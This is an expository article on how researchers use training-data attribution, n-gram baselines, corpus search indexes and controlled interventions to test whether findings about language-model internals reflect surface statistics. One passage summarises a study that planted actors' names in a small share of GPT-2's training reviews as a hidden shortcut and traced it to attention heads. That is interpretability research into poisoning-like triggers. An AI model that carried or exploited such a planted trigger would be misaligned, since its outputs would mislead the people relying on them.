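# Using pretraining data attribution to rule out shortcut explanations of model internals

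## What counts as a shortcut explanation of a model's internals

Given the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a language model will usually continue, correctly, with "Sweden". It may have stored this fact about Lindgren during training, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, and the output is the same either way. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to criticise earlier work on factual recall, which had treated every correct answer as recall. The paper then sorts completions by how the model produced them.

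The same ambiguity affects claims about a model's internals, meaning its parameters and the numbers it computes while it runs. Interpretability researchers have reported directions that encode latitude and layers that seem to look up facts, but a simple pattern in the training text might produce the same structure. To find out whether it does, researchers need to examine that text. They can use training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour, or one of its components, to particular training examples, along with simpler checks such as counting and searching the text.

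### The basic vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first learns by predicting the next token throughout its pretraining corpus, which often contains trillions of tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates one layer at a time. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's position separately. Several studies describe the MLP sublayers as something like a dictionary, where the model looks up what it has learned about a name or a word.

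A probe is a small separate model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from activations. For example, it might predict a city's latitude from the activations that the city's name produces. If the probe succeeds on cities outside its training set, the activations carry information about latitude. Causal tracing instead intervenes in the model. The researcher corrupts the words "Astrid Lindgren" in the input so that "Sweden" becomes unlikely, then restores the original activations one at a time and records which ones make "Sweden" likely again.

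An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Two terms co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of training text, which can be a window of a few words, a training sequence (the block of text that the model processes at once) or a whole document. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained their own models, so they could count co-occurrence in 512-token chunks of the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, were also interested in co-occurrence within training sequences. Because most developers do not release their data, they instead counted co-occurrence within documents, using about 4.8 billion public ones. The two counts can differ because developers cut long documents into several sequences and often pack short ones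 together. Two names can therefore appear in the same document but never in the same sequence, or in the same sequence but in different documents.

### A definition, and five kinds

A surface statistic is a property of the training text that a program can compute without interpreting the text, such as how often "Lindgren" and "Sweden" appear in the same document. A shortcut explanation is the hypothesis that a surface statistic accounts for a finding about a model's internals, so the richer mechanism proposed to explain it is unnecessary.

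A shortcut explanation has to name a statistic, the finding it would explain, and the mechanism it would replace. "The model is only doing statistics" is too general to qualify. Everything a model learns in pretraining comes from regularities in text, including any real mechanism it may have, so the claim applies whether or not a finding reflects a real mechanism and can't be tested.

Five kinds of shortcut explanation come up repeatedly. Saynova and colleagues demonstrate three of them with invented people and places. The training text can't have contained facts about these, but the models still gave the same answers across several rewordings of the prompt. The completions below come from GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model.

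- Word overlap: the model completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell", which is already there in the name.
- Name bias: it makes Hirashima Hideyoshi, who does not exist, a citizen of Japan.
- An answer favoured by the wording of the prompt: it makes Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada, and "Canada" is still among its likeliest answers when "He" or "She" replaces the name.

The other two need no invented names.

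- Subject-answer co-occurrence: Yang and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out the year and then the host. It could also say "United States" because that phrase and Johansson's name so often appear together.
- Shared vocabulary: stories about grief share many words even when none of them contains the word "grief", as Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, points out. A probe that seems to detect a character's grief may be detecting those words.

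Shared vocabulary is the least obvious of these shortcuts because no single word or pair of words reveals it. It also remains when researchers keep the property's name out of the test material, which is the most natural precaution.

### What a shortcut explanation is not

Verbatim memorisation is a narrower kind of shortcut. *FictionalQA* (2025) tests for it by prompting the model with the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly. The paper also reports that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. Memorisation requires that the model saw the content or a near-duplicate of it, a condition that *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) includes in its definition. Name bias does not require this, since the model writes "Japan" for the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi even though there is no passage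 about him to reproduce. Invented cases therefore separate the two fairly well, because only a surface pattern can carry over to them.

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, or close equivalents, are in the training data, so that the score overstates what the model can do. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that answered one coding problem and then reproduced the next four problems in the test set, including a typo, though none of them was in its prompt. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) extends the idea to cases where learning to solve a training item is enough to solve the test item. Contamination can also produce a misleading internal finding, but a shortcut explanation can be true of a model that never saw a test item. For example, Swedish names and "Sweden" would co-occur just as often if no benchmark about birthplaces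 existed.

A probe can also be too powerful for its purpose. If it is flexible enough, it can learn the task itself and use the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict the labels. Random labels have no linguistic structure, so a probe can only get them right by learning them word by word. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the flexible probe and 26 for the linear one, even though the probes were almost equally accurate on the real task.

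A shortcut explanation says that the structure a probe finds is present in the activations but has a different source than claimed, such as a surface statistic. This differs from the problem of an overpowered probe, which adds structure that was not accessible in the activations. A clean result on a control task doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a simple, selective probe can also pick up a surface statistic.

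### The test as an argument in four steps

To decide between a shortcut and a richer mechanism, a researcher has to establish four things:

1. The statistic is present in the data that the model saw.
2. The statistic is enough to produce the finding.
3. The proposed mechanism implies some further result that the statistic does not.
4. On a test of that further result, the model's behaviour or internals fit one account and not the other.

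Searching the training corpus gives evidence about whether a pattern is present in it. For the Lindgren prompt, this would mean checking whether Swedish-sounding names and "Sweden" often appear together in the training text. If the developer has not released the corpus, researchers search a proxy corpus of public text instead. Finding the pattern in the proxy is decent evidence that the real corpus also contains it, but not finding it is weaker evidence of absence, because the real corpus may contain text that the proxy lacks.

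Researchers can test whether the statistic is enough by building a baseline predictor that uses only that statistic and measuring how much of the finding it reproduces. Barenholtz took published claims that language models represent places, dates, pain and emotions, and reran the analyses with static word vectors in place of the models' activations. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, learned from the words that appear near it and identical in every context. These vectors reproduced much of the decoding, though the language models did clearly better on several of the tests. A baseline like this gives a lower bound on how much word associations can explain. Averaging the vectors of a sentence discards word order, so a poor score may only mean that the baseline was too crude.

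Suppose that the pattern is in the corpus and that the baseline does as well as the model. It is tempting to stop here and declare the mechanism an illusion, but that does not follow. How far a finding should shift anyone's opinion depends on the ratio

P(finding | mechanism) / P(finding | shortcut),

and a successful baseline shows that this ratio is close to 1. The finding no longer favours the mechanism, and it doesn't favour the shortcut either. Barenholtz is careful on this point and does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, only that decoding accuracy cannot show that they have them.

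The remaining step is to find a case where the accounts predict different answers. Scarlett Johansson has a Swedish surname but was born in the United States. Given the prompt "Scarlett Johansson was born in", a model that goes by the sound of names should lean towards Sweden, while one that has stored the fact should give an American answer. An American answer would count against name bias for this prompt. It would not rule out the separate hypothesis that the model relies on "Johansson" and "New York" often appearing together, which is one reason to specify exactly which statistic is suspected. It also would not rule out name bias for less famous people, since a model may have stored facts about celebrities and fall back on names for everyone else.

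Three kinds of tool can supply such cases and decide them. Filtered test sets remove the items that a shortcut could answer. Yang and colleagues dropped every question whose subject and answer shared a document in their proxy corpus, along with questions that models could guess from the wording, and the models' success rate was about three times lower than on a comparable unfiltered set. Influence functions estimate how a measured quantity would change if a given training document counted for slightly more. For the Lindgren prompt, they could help show whether the documents with the most influence on "Sweden" are about Lindgren or about other people with similar names. Retraining is the most direct test, in which researchers remove the documents about Lindgren's birth from the corpus, train the model again and check whether it still gives the same answer. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*,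 Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) combine the last two tools, using influence estimates to identify the training text that matters for a single attention head and then retraining with that text removed or repeated.

Wu and colleagues worked through the whole argument in one case, and the shortcut explanation turned out to be the less well supported one. They trained small models on transcripts of adults talking with children, with notes on what was going on in the room. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing in the input marked "book" in the scene and "book" in conversation as the same word. The models still learned the link, and came to predict a spoken word more easily when the matching object was in the scene than when some other object was.

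The obvious shortcut explanation is that the effect occurs for pairs of tokens that often appeared in the same chunk of training text. Wu and colleagues counted the shared chunks for 100 nouns. At successive points in training, they measured the share of the effect's variation across nouns that the logarithm of this count explained. That share rose sharply early on, then fell while the effect kept growing. If the shortcut explained the effect, the share should have kept rising too. In LSTMs, an older type of network, the counts explained more and more of the variation, but the effect hardly grew.

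This is good evidence that raw co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the effect, although the falling curve could also reflect saturation. Once a model has seen every pair often enough, further occurrences may make no difference, and the counts would then stop predicting the effect even if the model had learned everything from co-occurrence. The LSTM comparison helps because it shows that the same co-occurrences do not produce the effect in every network.

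Researchers can also write test items to check for a shortcut. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to tell from a model's activations what a user's request calls for, such as whether it needs outside information or changes something in the world. The probes got all the labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary requests, depending on the model. Ordinary requests are full of words that give away the labels, so the researchers also wrote 220 misleading ones. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" suggests a live inventory lookup, but the request already contains the number the user wants. On this set, the probes beat the best baseline built on word counts or sentence embeddings by roughly 20 to 24 percentage points, which is strong evidence that they were not just picking up cue words. Choo and colleagues did not search any pretraining corpus, so their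 result does not show what in the training text gave rise to the structure the probes detected.

### Why ablation and patching cannot settle it alone

One objection is that training data is unnecessary because researchers can intervene on a model's components directly. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero. Patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. If the model's answer changes, the component had some effect on it.

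Some of the problems with evidence from interventions are technical. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a successful patch shows that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output, but not whether the set is necessary or whether other routes would work as well. Ablation can understate an attention head's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for its removal. Some of an intervention's effect may also come from the size of the disturbance, so *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each intervention on a vision model with an arbitrary one of equal size at the same place.

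Better technique would not remove the deeper problem, which is that an intervention can show that the behaviour depends on a component, but the result may fit several accounts of what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between a component's causal relevance and its causal role. A component that responds to a shortcut is as causally relevant as any other, so showing relevance does not rule out a shortcut explanation.

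In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative, after planting actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews so that one name always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. The model's accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original names and 54% with the "bad" actor's name inserted. Using patching, they traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers, above all one that attended strongly to the planted name and pushed the output towards one label. A researcher who knew only that these heads drove the classification might reasonably have called them sentiment heads, although they had learned to respond to an actor's name.

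Causal tracing on the Lindgren prompt runs into the same difficulty. Corrupting "Astrid Lindgren" removes both the person's identity and the Swedish sound of the name. If restoring some activation brings back the answer "Sweden", that activation may carry a stored fact about Lindgren or only the information that the name sounds Swedish.

Interventions are much more informative when the two inputs differ only in the respect that is in dispute. One such comparison would replace Lindgren with someone who was born elsewhere but whose name sounds equally Swedish. Eshuijs and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they had planted the correlation in the training data themselves. They swapped the planted name for a neutral one of the same length and gender. With an ordinary pretrained model, someone first has to find the correlation in the corpus.

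## Counting word sequences: n-gram baselines for predictions, neurons and heads

The simplest correlation to look for in a corpus is which token tends to follow which. An n-gram model uses nothing else. To predict the next token, it takes the last n − 1 tokens as its context, finds every place where that context occurs in the corpus, and counts what follows:

P(next token | context) = count(context + next token) / count(context)

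An n-gram model has no information about people or countries beyond its counts of word sequences. If it predicts "Sweden" after "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a language model could in principle have reached the same answer by counting. Researchers therefore use n-gram models as baselines for a language model's predictions and for its individual neurons, features and attention heads.

### From word counts to the ∞-gram model

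Take a corpus of five sentences and treat each word as one token:

- Ingrid was born in Sweden
- Lars was born in Sweden
- Marie was born in France
- Marie lives in France
- Paul lives in France

For the prompt "Marie was born in", the prediction depends on how much of the prompt the model uses.

| n | Context | Occurrences | P(Sweden) | P(France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | in | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
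| 3 | born in | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | was born in | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Marie was born in | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The favoured answer switches from France to Sweden and back. Longer contexts are more specific but rarer, and many never occur. "Paul was born in" is not in the corpus, so a 5-gram model has no counts to base a prediction on.

When a candidate token has a count of zero, the usual remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest token of the context and counts again. For "Paul was born in", it drops "Paul", uses "was born in" and gives "Sweden" 2/3. A common variant called stupid backoff also multiplies the score by 0.4 for each token it drops. After "Marie was born in", "France" scores 1 and "Sweden" scores 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27. These scores add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities, but they can still rank the candidates.

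*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit on n. Its ∞-gram model uses the longest context that occurs in the corpus, whether or not the predicted word ever follows it, so the probabilities always sum to 1. "Sweden" gets a probability of zero after "Marie was born in" because that context occurs in the corpus but "Sweden" never follows it. The effective n is the length of the context used plus one, which is 5 for the Marie prompt and 4 for the Paul prompt.

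They built this model from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public training corpus, using an index that makes such counts fast. They removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, because the model could otherwise have copied the answers. On human-written text, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The figure rose above 75% when the effective n was 16 or more. For over half of all tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matched context, and that continuation was right 75% of the time.

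The ∞-gram model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at recalling facts. The Paul prompt shows one way this can happen. Because no sentence gives Paul's birthplace, the model predicts whatever usually follows "was born in".

### How much of a transformer's behaviour the counts reproduce

The 47% figure describes how predictable human text is. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tests how closely a transformer's predictions follow the counts. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote.

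Nguyen's rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams because they can keep each context token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", one rule looks up all three words, another looks up only "the dog", and a third looks up "the", any word, and "dog". The wildcard rule pools the evidence from "the brown dog" and "the furry dog", which makes sense if the adjective has little effect on what comes next.

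For each token in 100 held-out stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose predicted probabilities were closest to the transformer's and then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top choice. The table gives the percentage of tokens on which they agreed.

| Rules available | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
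| Unbroken contexts of any length up to the limit | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| One fixed backoff rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

A different measure of closeness raised the best result to 79%, and a larger model trained on Wikipedia reached 68%.

These numbers are high, but the rule was chosen after seeing the transformer's answer, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will match by luck. The fixed backoff rule, which is not chosen this way, matched 56.7% of predictions, 21 points fewer. The gap comes partly from better rules and partly from hindsight, and the experiment does not separate the two. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them, because explaining them would require specifying in advance which rule applies. Two predictors that are both often right will also inevitably agree some of the time, and the transformer's top choice was the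 actual next token 69.6% of the time.

Two of Nguyen's other results help in deciding where an n-gram account is plausible. First, Nguyen trained the model five times on the same data in different orders. Where the five models made similar predictions, an n-gram rule usually came close to those predictions, even if the context was rare. Second, the model's predictions moved towards simple rules early in training, but later moved away from rules with four tokens of context or fewer while continuing to approach rules with six or seven. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that co-occurrence within a chunk of training text explained their models' behaviour best early in training. A shortcut that fits an early checkpoint may therefore fit the finished model much less well.

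Rules like these cover only a few neighbouring tokens, whereas a question and its answer may be paragraphs apart in a training document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, developed a count for such cases, which they call a task-gram model. It works as follows:

1. Take example questions and answers from a task, and pair each n-gram in a question with each n-gram in its answer. Keep the pairs that a text-embedding model rates as similar in meaning.
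2. Count the documents in the training corpus that contain both n-grams of a pair, and divide by the number of occurrences of the question n-gram.
3. Check whether the language model gives higher probabilities to the answer n-grams for which this ratio is higher.

They measure the last step with a rank correlation and call the result distributional memorisation. Unlike verbatim memorisation, it doesn't require the model to reproduce any passage. They apply it to Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, so they can take counts from the actual training corpus rather than a proxy.

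The correlation with the corpus was strongest on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where it was above 0.35 and grew with model size. It was above 0.25 for the knowledge-based subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, but shrank as models grew. It was generally weaker for MMLU subjects that need calculation or logic, and also shrank with model size. Translation showed no significant correlation. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that appeared in no training document, which the researchers took as a sign of generalisation. They reached a similar conclusion about grade-school mathematics, but that evidence is weaker because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

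Even a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation in the ranking unexplained, so counts fall well short of explaining trivia answers. In translation, the model's probabilities did not track the ratios, but quality did improve with the number of relevant pairs in the corpus. Wang and colleagues point out that more relevant data could improve performance by helping a model generalise, so a link between frequency and accuracy is poor evidence of memorisation on its own.

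The ∞-gram model can replace the task-gram model in the same correlation, though it never gave a higher value in the trivia and exam results. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses the ∞-gram version to track how closely a model's outputs match its corpus during training.

### Does a component detect words or meanings?

A neuron, feature or attention head might respond to particular words or to what they mean. It is hard to tell which from ordinary text, because the words and the meaning usually appear together.

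Suppose that a neuron is active on "She was born in Sweden". One test keeps the n-gram "born in" and changes the meaning, as in "Stars are born in clouds of gas". The reverse test keeps the meaning and changes the words, as in "Her birthplace is Sweden". There are four possible results:

- If the neuron is active only for the stars, it is probably a word-pair detector.
- If it is active only for "birthplace", it probably responds to something like a person's origin.
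- If it is active for both, it may respond to a broader idea, or to several unrelated n-grams.
- If it is active for neither, it may need both the wording and the context, for example "born in" after a person's name.

A real test needs many sentences of each kind, since any single sentence differs from the original in several ways.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied a similar standard to natural text. They studied the MLP neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. Each neuron is either active or exactly zero, so activations are easy to count. A neuron qualified as a token detector if a set of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it was active at least 95% of the time that one of those tokens appeared.

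The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, a small minority given that it has more than 35,000 per layer. Most detected variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The criteria provide strong evidence that these neurons respond to particular tokens rather than to meaning. The detectors were in the first half of the network, and successive layers mostly covered different tokens. Similar neurons detected two- and three-token sequences.

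Knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to know what the neuron does. One detector for "weather" raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, and lowered the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors lowered the scores of the tokens that activated them. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model uses these detectors to remove information about the current token before predicting the next one.

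Attention heads are harder to test this way because they combine information from several positions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) pairs heads with neurons that promote a particular next token. Removing a head lowered that token's probability, especially on prompts where the head had been active. Some heads don't fit any list of n-grams. Induction heads, for example, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt.

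### A small part of the model that predicts word pairs

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched a model's parameters for a small set that would behave like a bigram model if all the others, apart from the embeddings and normalisation layers, were set to zero. The search learned which parameters to keep without changing their values.

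They found such subnetworks in every model they tried, up to a billion parameters. About 10 million parameters were enough regardless of the model's size, and most of them were in the MLP sublayers, especially the first. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings matched the bigram model closely, with a correlation of 0.959 between their surprisals (negative log probabilities) for the actual next tokens. The full model's correlation with the bigram model was only 0.632, so the full model does a great deal that bigrams don't capture.

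The existence of these subnetworks is weak evidence by itself, because a search over millions of parameters can create the behaviour it is meant to find, as an overly flexible probe can. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in randomly initialised models, though these fitted the bigram model less well, particularly without trained embeddings.

Ablation provides much better evidence. Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model severely damaged its predictions, and the model repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random parameters, distributed the same way across layers, had almost no effect. The trained model therefore depends on the bigram subnetwork, although the subnetwork's parameters may also contribute to more complex predictions.

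The subnetworks also persisted through training. In the billion-parameter model, their closest match to the bigram model came more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's. A shortcut can therefore remain inside a model after it stops dominating the output.

### The BERT neuron that changed its meaning

Researchers often interpret a neuron by searching a text collection for the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can be misleading. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total.

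Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those asking what a song means. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and probably misinterpreted the neuron.

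The problem was common. The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top-sentence lists for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences.

Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences with the highest activations along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top ten come from a different cluster each time. The apparent meaning of neuron 221 came largely from the text that the researchers searched.

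This affects n-gram explanations too. A neuron whose top sentences all start with a date in one collection may respond to much else in another, so calling it a date detector could be a mistake. The problem is smaller for Voita and colleagues because they used several kinds of text and required a neuron's tokens to account for nearly all its activations. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons tied to one next token are also less vulnerable, and draws each set of examples from at least two parts of the Pile.

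### Sparse-autoencoder features

More recent work often studies features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one idea. They usually name a feature after the text that activates it, so the same doubts apply to features as to neurons.

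Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They suggest this happens because some short sequences are over a million times more common than others in the SAE's training text. An SAE can reduce its average error by using features to reconstruct the common sequences. The resulting features may reflect word frequencies more than how GPT-2 works. A minority of features in one later layer did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

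To reduce the problem, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a lookup table with one stored vector per token, so that features no longer had to encode the token itself. In SAEs trained this way, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined the same GPT-2 SAEs with a much stricter definition, which required one complete word and its variants to dominate a feature's strongest activations. Only 364 of nearly 295,000 features qualified, and 91% of those were in the first layer. With the loosest thresholds they tried, which also allowed fragments of words, 7,171 qualified. Dooms and Wilhelm get far higher figures because they feed in tokens without context and see which features respond. A feature can pass that test even if it also responds to other things. The number of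 features that count as "just tokens" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

The strictest test so far concerns features that supposedly represent reasoning. Earlier studies found these features by comparing text that works through a problem with text that doesn't, but the two also differ in wording, since worked solutions are full of words like "wait" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 100 best candidate features in both directions for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

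They first inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The cutoff was lenient, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the three models they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of features passed a cutoff of 0.8 standard deviations.

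Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the feature, often through phrases like "Let's break down". Others were paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

This is good evidence that none of these features cleanly detects reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they are unrelated to reasoning, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a feature that usually tracked reasoning could still fail. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model spreads information about reasoning across many features.

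Some researchers now check for surface explanations when they count features. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) classifies 1,000 sampled features, using ten strong activations of each. A feature counts as a concept only if the concept fits at least six of the ten activations and no surface rule, such as an exact token or a fixed phrase, is enough to explain the feature.

### What agreement with an n-gram rule shows

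A transformer can give the same answers as an n-gram rule without computing that rule. In the five-sentence corpus, counting gives "France" after "Marie was born in", but so would a model that had stored Marie's birthplace. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) makes the related point that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but this doesn't show that they rely on one in practice.

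The Paul prompt would be more informative. Counting favours "Sweden", because two of the three people in the corpus with a stated birthplace were born there. If a transformer assigned a high probability to "France", it would have to be using something other than these counts, perhaps the sentence about where Paul lives.

A model's predictions can disagree with the n-gram counts and still come from a shortcut. For instance, name bias can give a model the right answer for Swedish names whose exact sequence never appeared in training. An n-gram table would miss this pattern because it treats every name as unrelated to the others. Nguyen suggests that rules over categories of words might describe larger models better, although nobody yet has a suitable set.

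In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) released counts of all contiguous sequences of up to six tokens in the full Dolma 3 corpus, the pretraining data for the open Olmo 3 models. Researchers studying those models can now use these counts to build baselines without processing the corpus themselves.

N-gram counts do not show whether two distant words appear in the same document, so they can't replace the task-gram count. The 797-gigabyte table that Magnusson and colleagues used in their experiments also omits contexts that occur fewer than 265 times and keeps only the 32 most common continuations of each remaining context. A sequence missing from such a table may still occur in the pretraining data, which matters most for rare names and facts.

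They used the counts to improve language models. They trained models that receive the likely next tokens from the table as an extra input, and ordinary transformers needed 46% to 89% more computing power to predict text equally well. Because the table is separate from the learned parameters, a researcher can edit or replace its entries without retraining and observe how the predictions change. In an ordinary transformer, n-gram information is mixed in with everything else the parameters encode, so researchers cannot remove it as cleanly.

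## Searching training corpora of trillions of tokens

A table of n-gram counts grows so fast with n that its builders have to leave out most rare sequences. Liu and colleagues, who built the ∞-gram model, estimate that a table of 5-grams for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. A search index avoids this problem by keeping the whole text, along with a record that lets a program find any phrase quickly. A researcher can then count a phrase of any length, however rare, and read the documents that contain it. For the Lindgren prompt, the researcher would count the documents that mention both "Astrid Lindgren" and "Sweden", and read some of them to check whether they give her birthplace.

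### How a suffix array counts a phrase

Infini-gram, the search engine behind the ∞-gram model, uses a suffix array. To build one for the text "the cat saw the cat run", number the words from 0. Each position starts a suffix, which runs from there to the end of the text. Then sort the six suffixes alphabetically:

| Place | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | cat run |
| 2 | 1 | cat saw the cat run |
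| 3 | 5 | run |
| 4 | 2 | saw the cat run |
| 5 | 3 | the cat run |
| 6 | 0 | the cat saw the cat run |

The suffix array lists the suffixes' starting positions in sorted order: 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, 0. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. Those that begin with "the cat" fill the last two places, so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 3 and 0.

A program finds this block by binary search. It compares the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a text of N tokens takes about log₂ N comparisons, or about 40 for a trillion tokens, and doubling the corpus adds only one more. The program searches twice, for the first and last places in the block, and gets the count from the distance between them. It can therefore count a phrase that occurs a million times about as quickly as one that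 occurs twice.

The index is large, though, at 7 bytes per token, or 7 TB per trillion tokens. Infini-gram stores each token as a 2-byte number, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. The other five bytes store one starting position per token, because four could distinguish only about 4.3 billion positions. Five are enough for about 1.1 trillion, and Infini-gram splits bigger corpora into parts that fit within this limit.

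Liu and colleagues used infini-gram to index RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine with 128 CPUs. Counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average and needs no GPU, because the index stays on disk. Their indexes of RedPajama and three other public corpora cover 5 trillion tokens. Infini-gram can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases, so it can be used to check for co-occurrence.

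*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits far more text into less space with an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that is common in bioinformatics. The index's main component lists the symbol that comes just before each suffix, with the suffixes in sorted order. If each word counts as one symbol, the list for the cat text is "the, the, cat, cat, saw", followed by a marker for the start of the text. To count "the cat", the program works backwards from "cat". The suffixes that begin with "cat" are the first two in sorted order, and the first two entries in the list are both "the", so "the cat" occurs twice.

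Repeated entries tend to end up side by side in this list, so it compresses well. The program can also rebuild the original text from the list, so no separate copy is necessary. Infini-gram mini keeps only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and computes the others as required. Its index is 44% of the size of the text.

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text, including three large crawls of the web from early 2025, in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual CPUs. The compression makes searches slower. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a 1,000-byte string can take 25 seconds. The index works on raw bytes instead of tokens, so a search for "cat" also counts "category" unless the researcher adds the surrounding spaces.

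### Counting by document and by training sequence

To find documents in which terms co-occur, researchers often use *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD), which Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built on the search engine Elasticsearch. Elasticsearch uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents that mention both Lindgren and Sweden, it takes those on both lists. WIMBD covers ten corpora with more than 35 TB of text, and its developers ran it on a machine with 224 CPUs and 882 GB of memory, plus a cluster of servers for the index. Yang and colleagues used it to build their test set of two-step questions.

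WIMBD's document counts can be misleading when documents are long, because it counts any two names in the same document as co-occurring. The longest document in the Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has 28 million tokens. The Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the encyclopedia would fill more than 13,000 training sequences.

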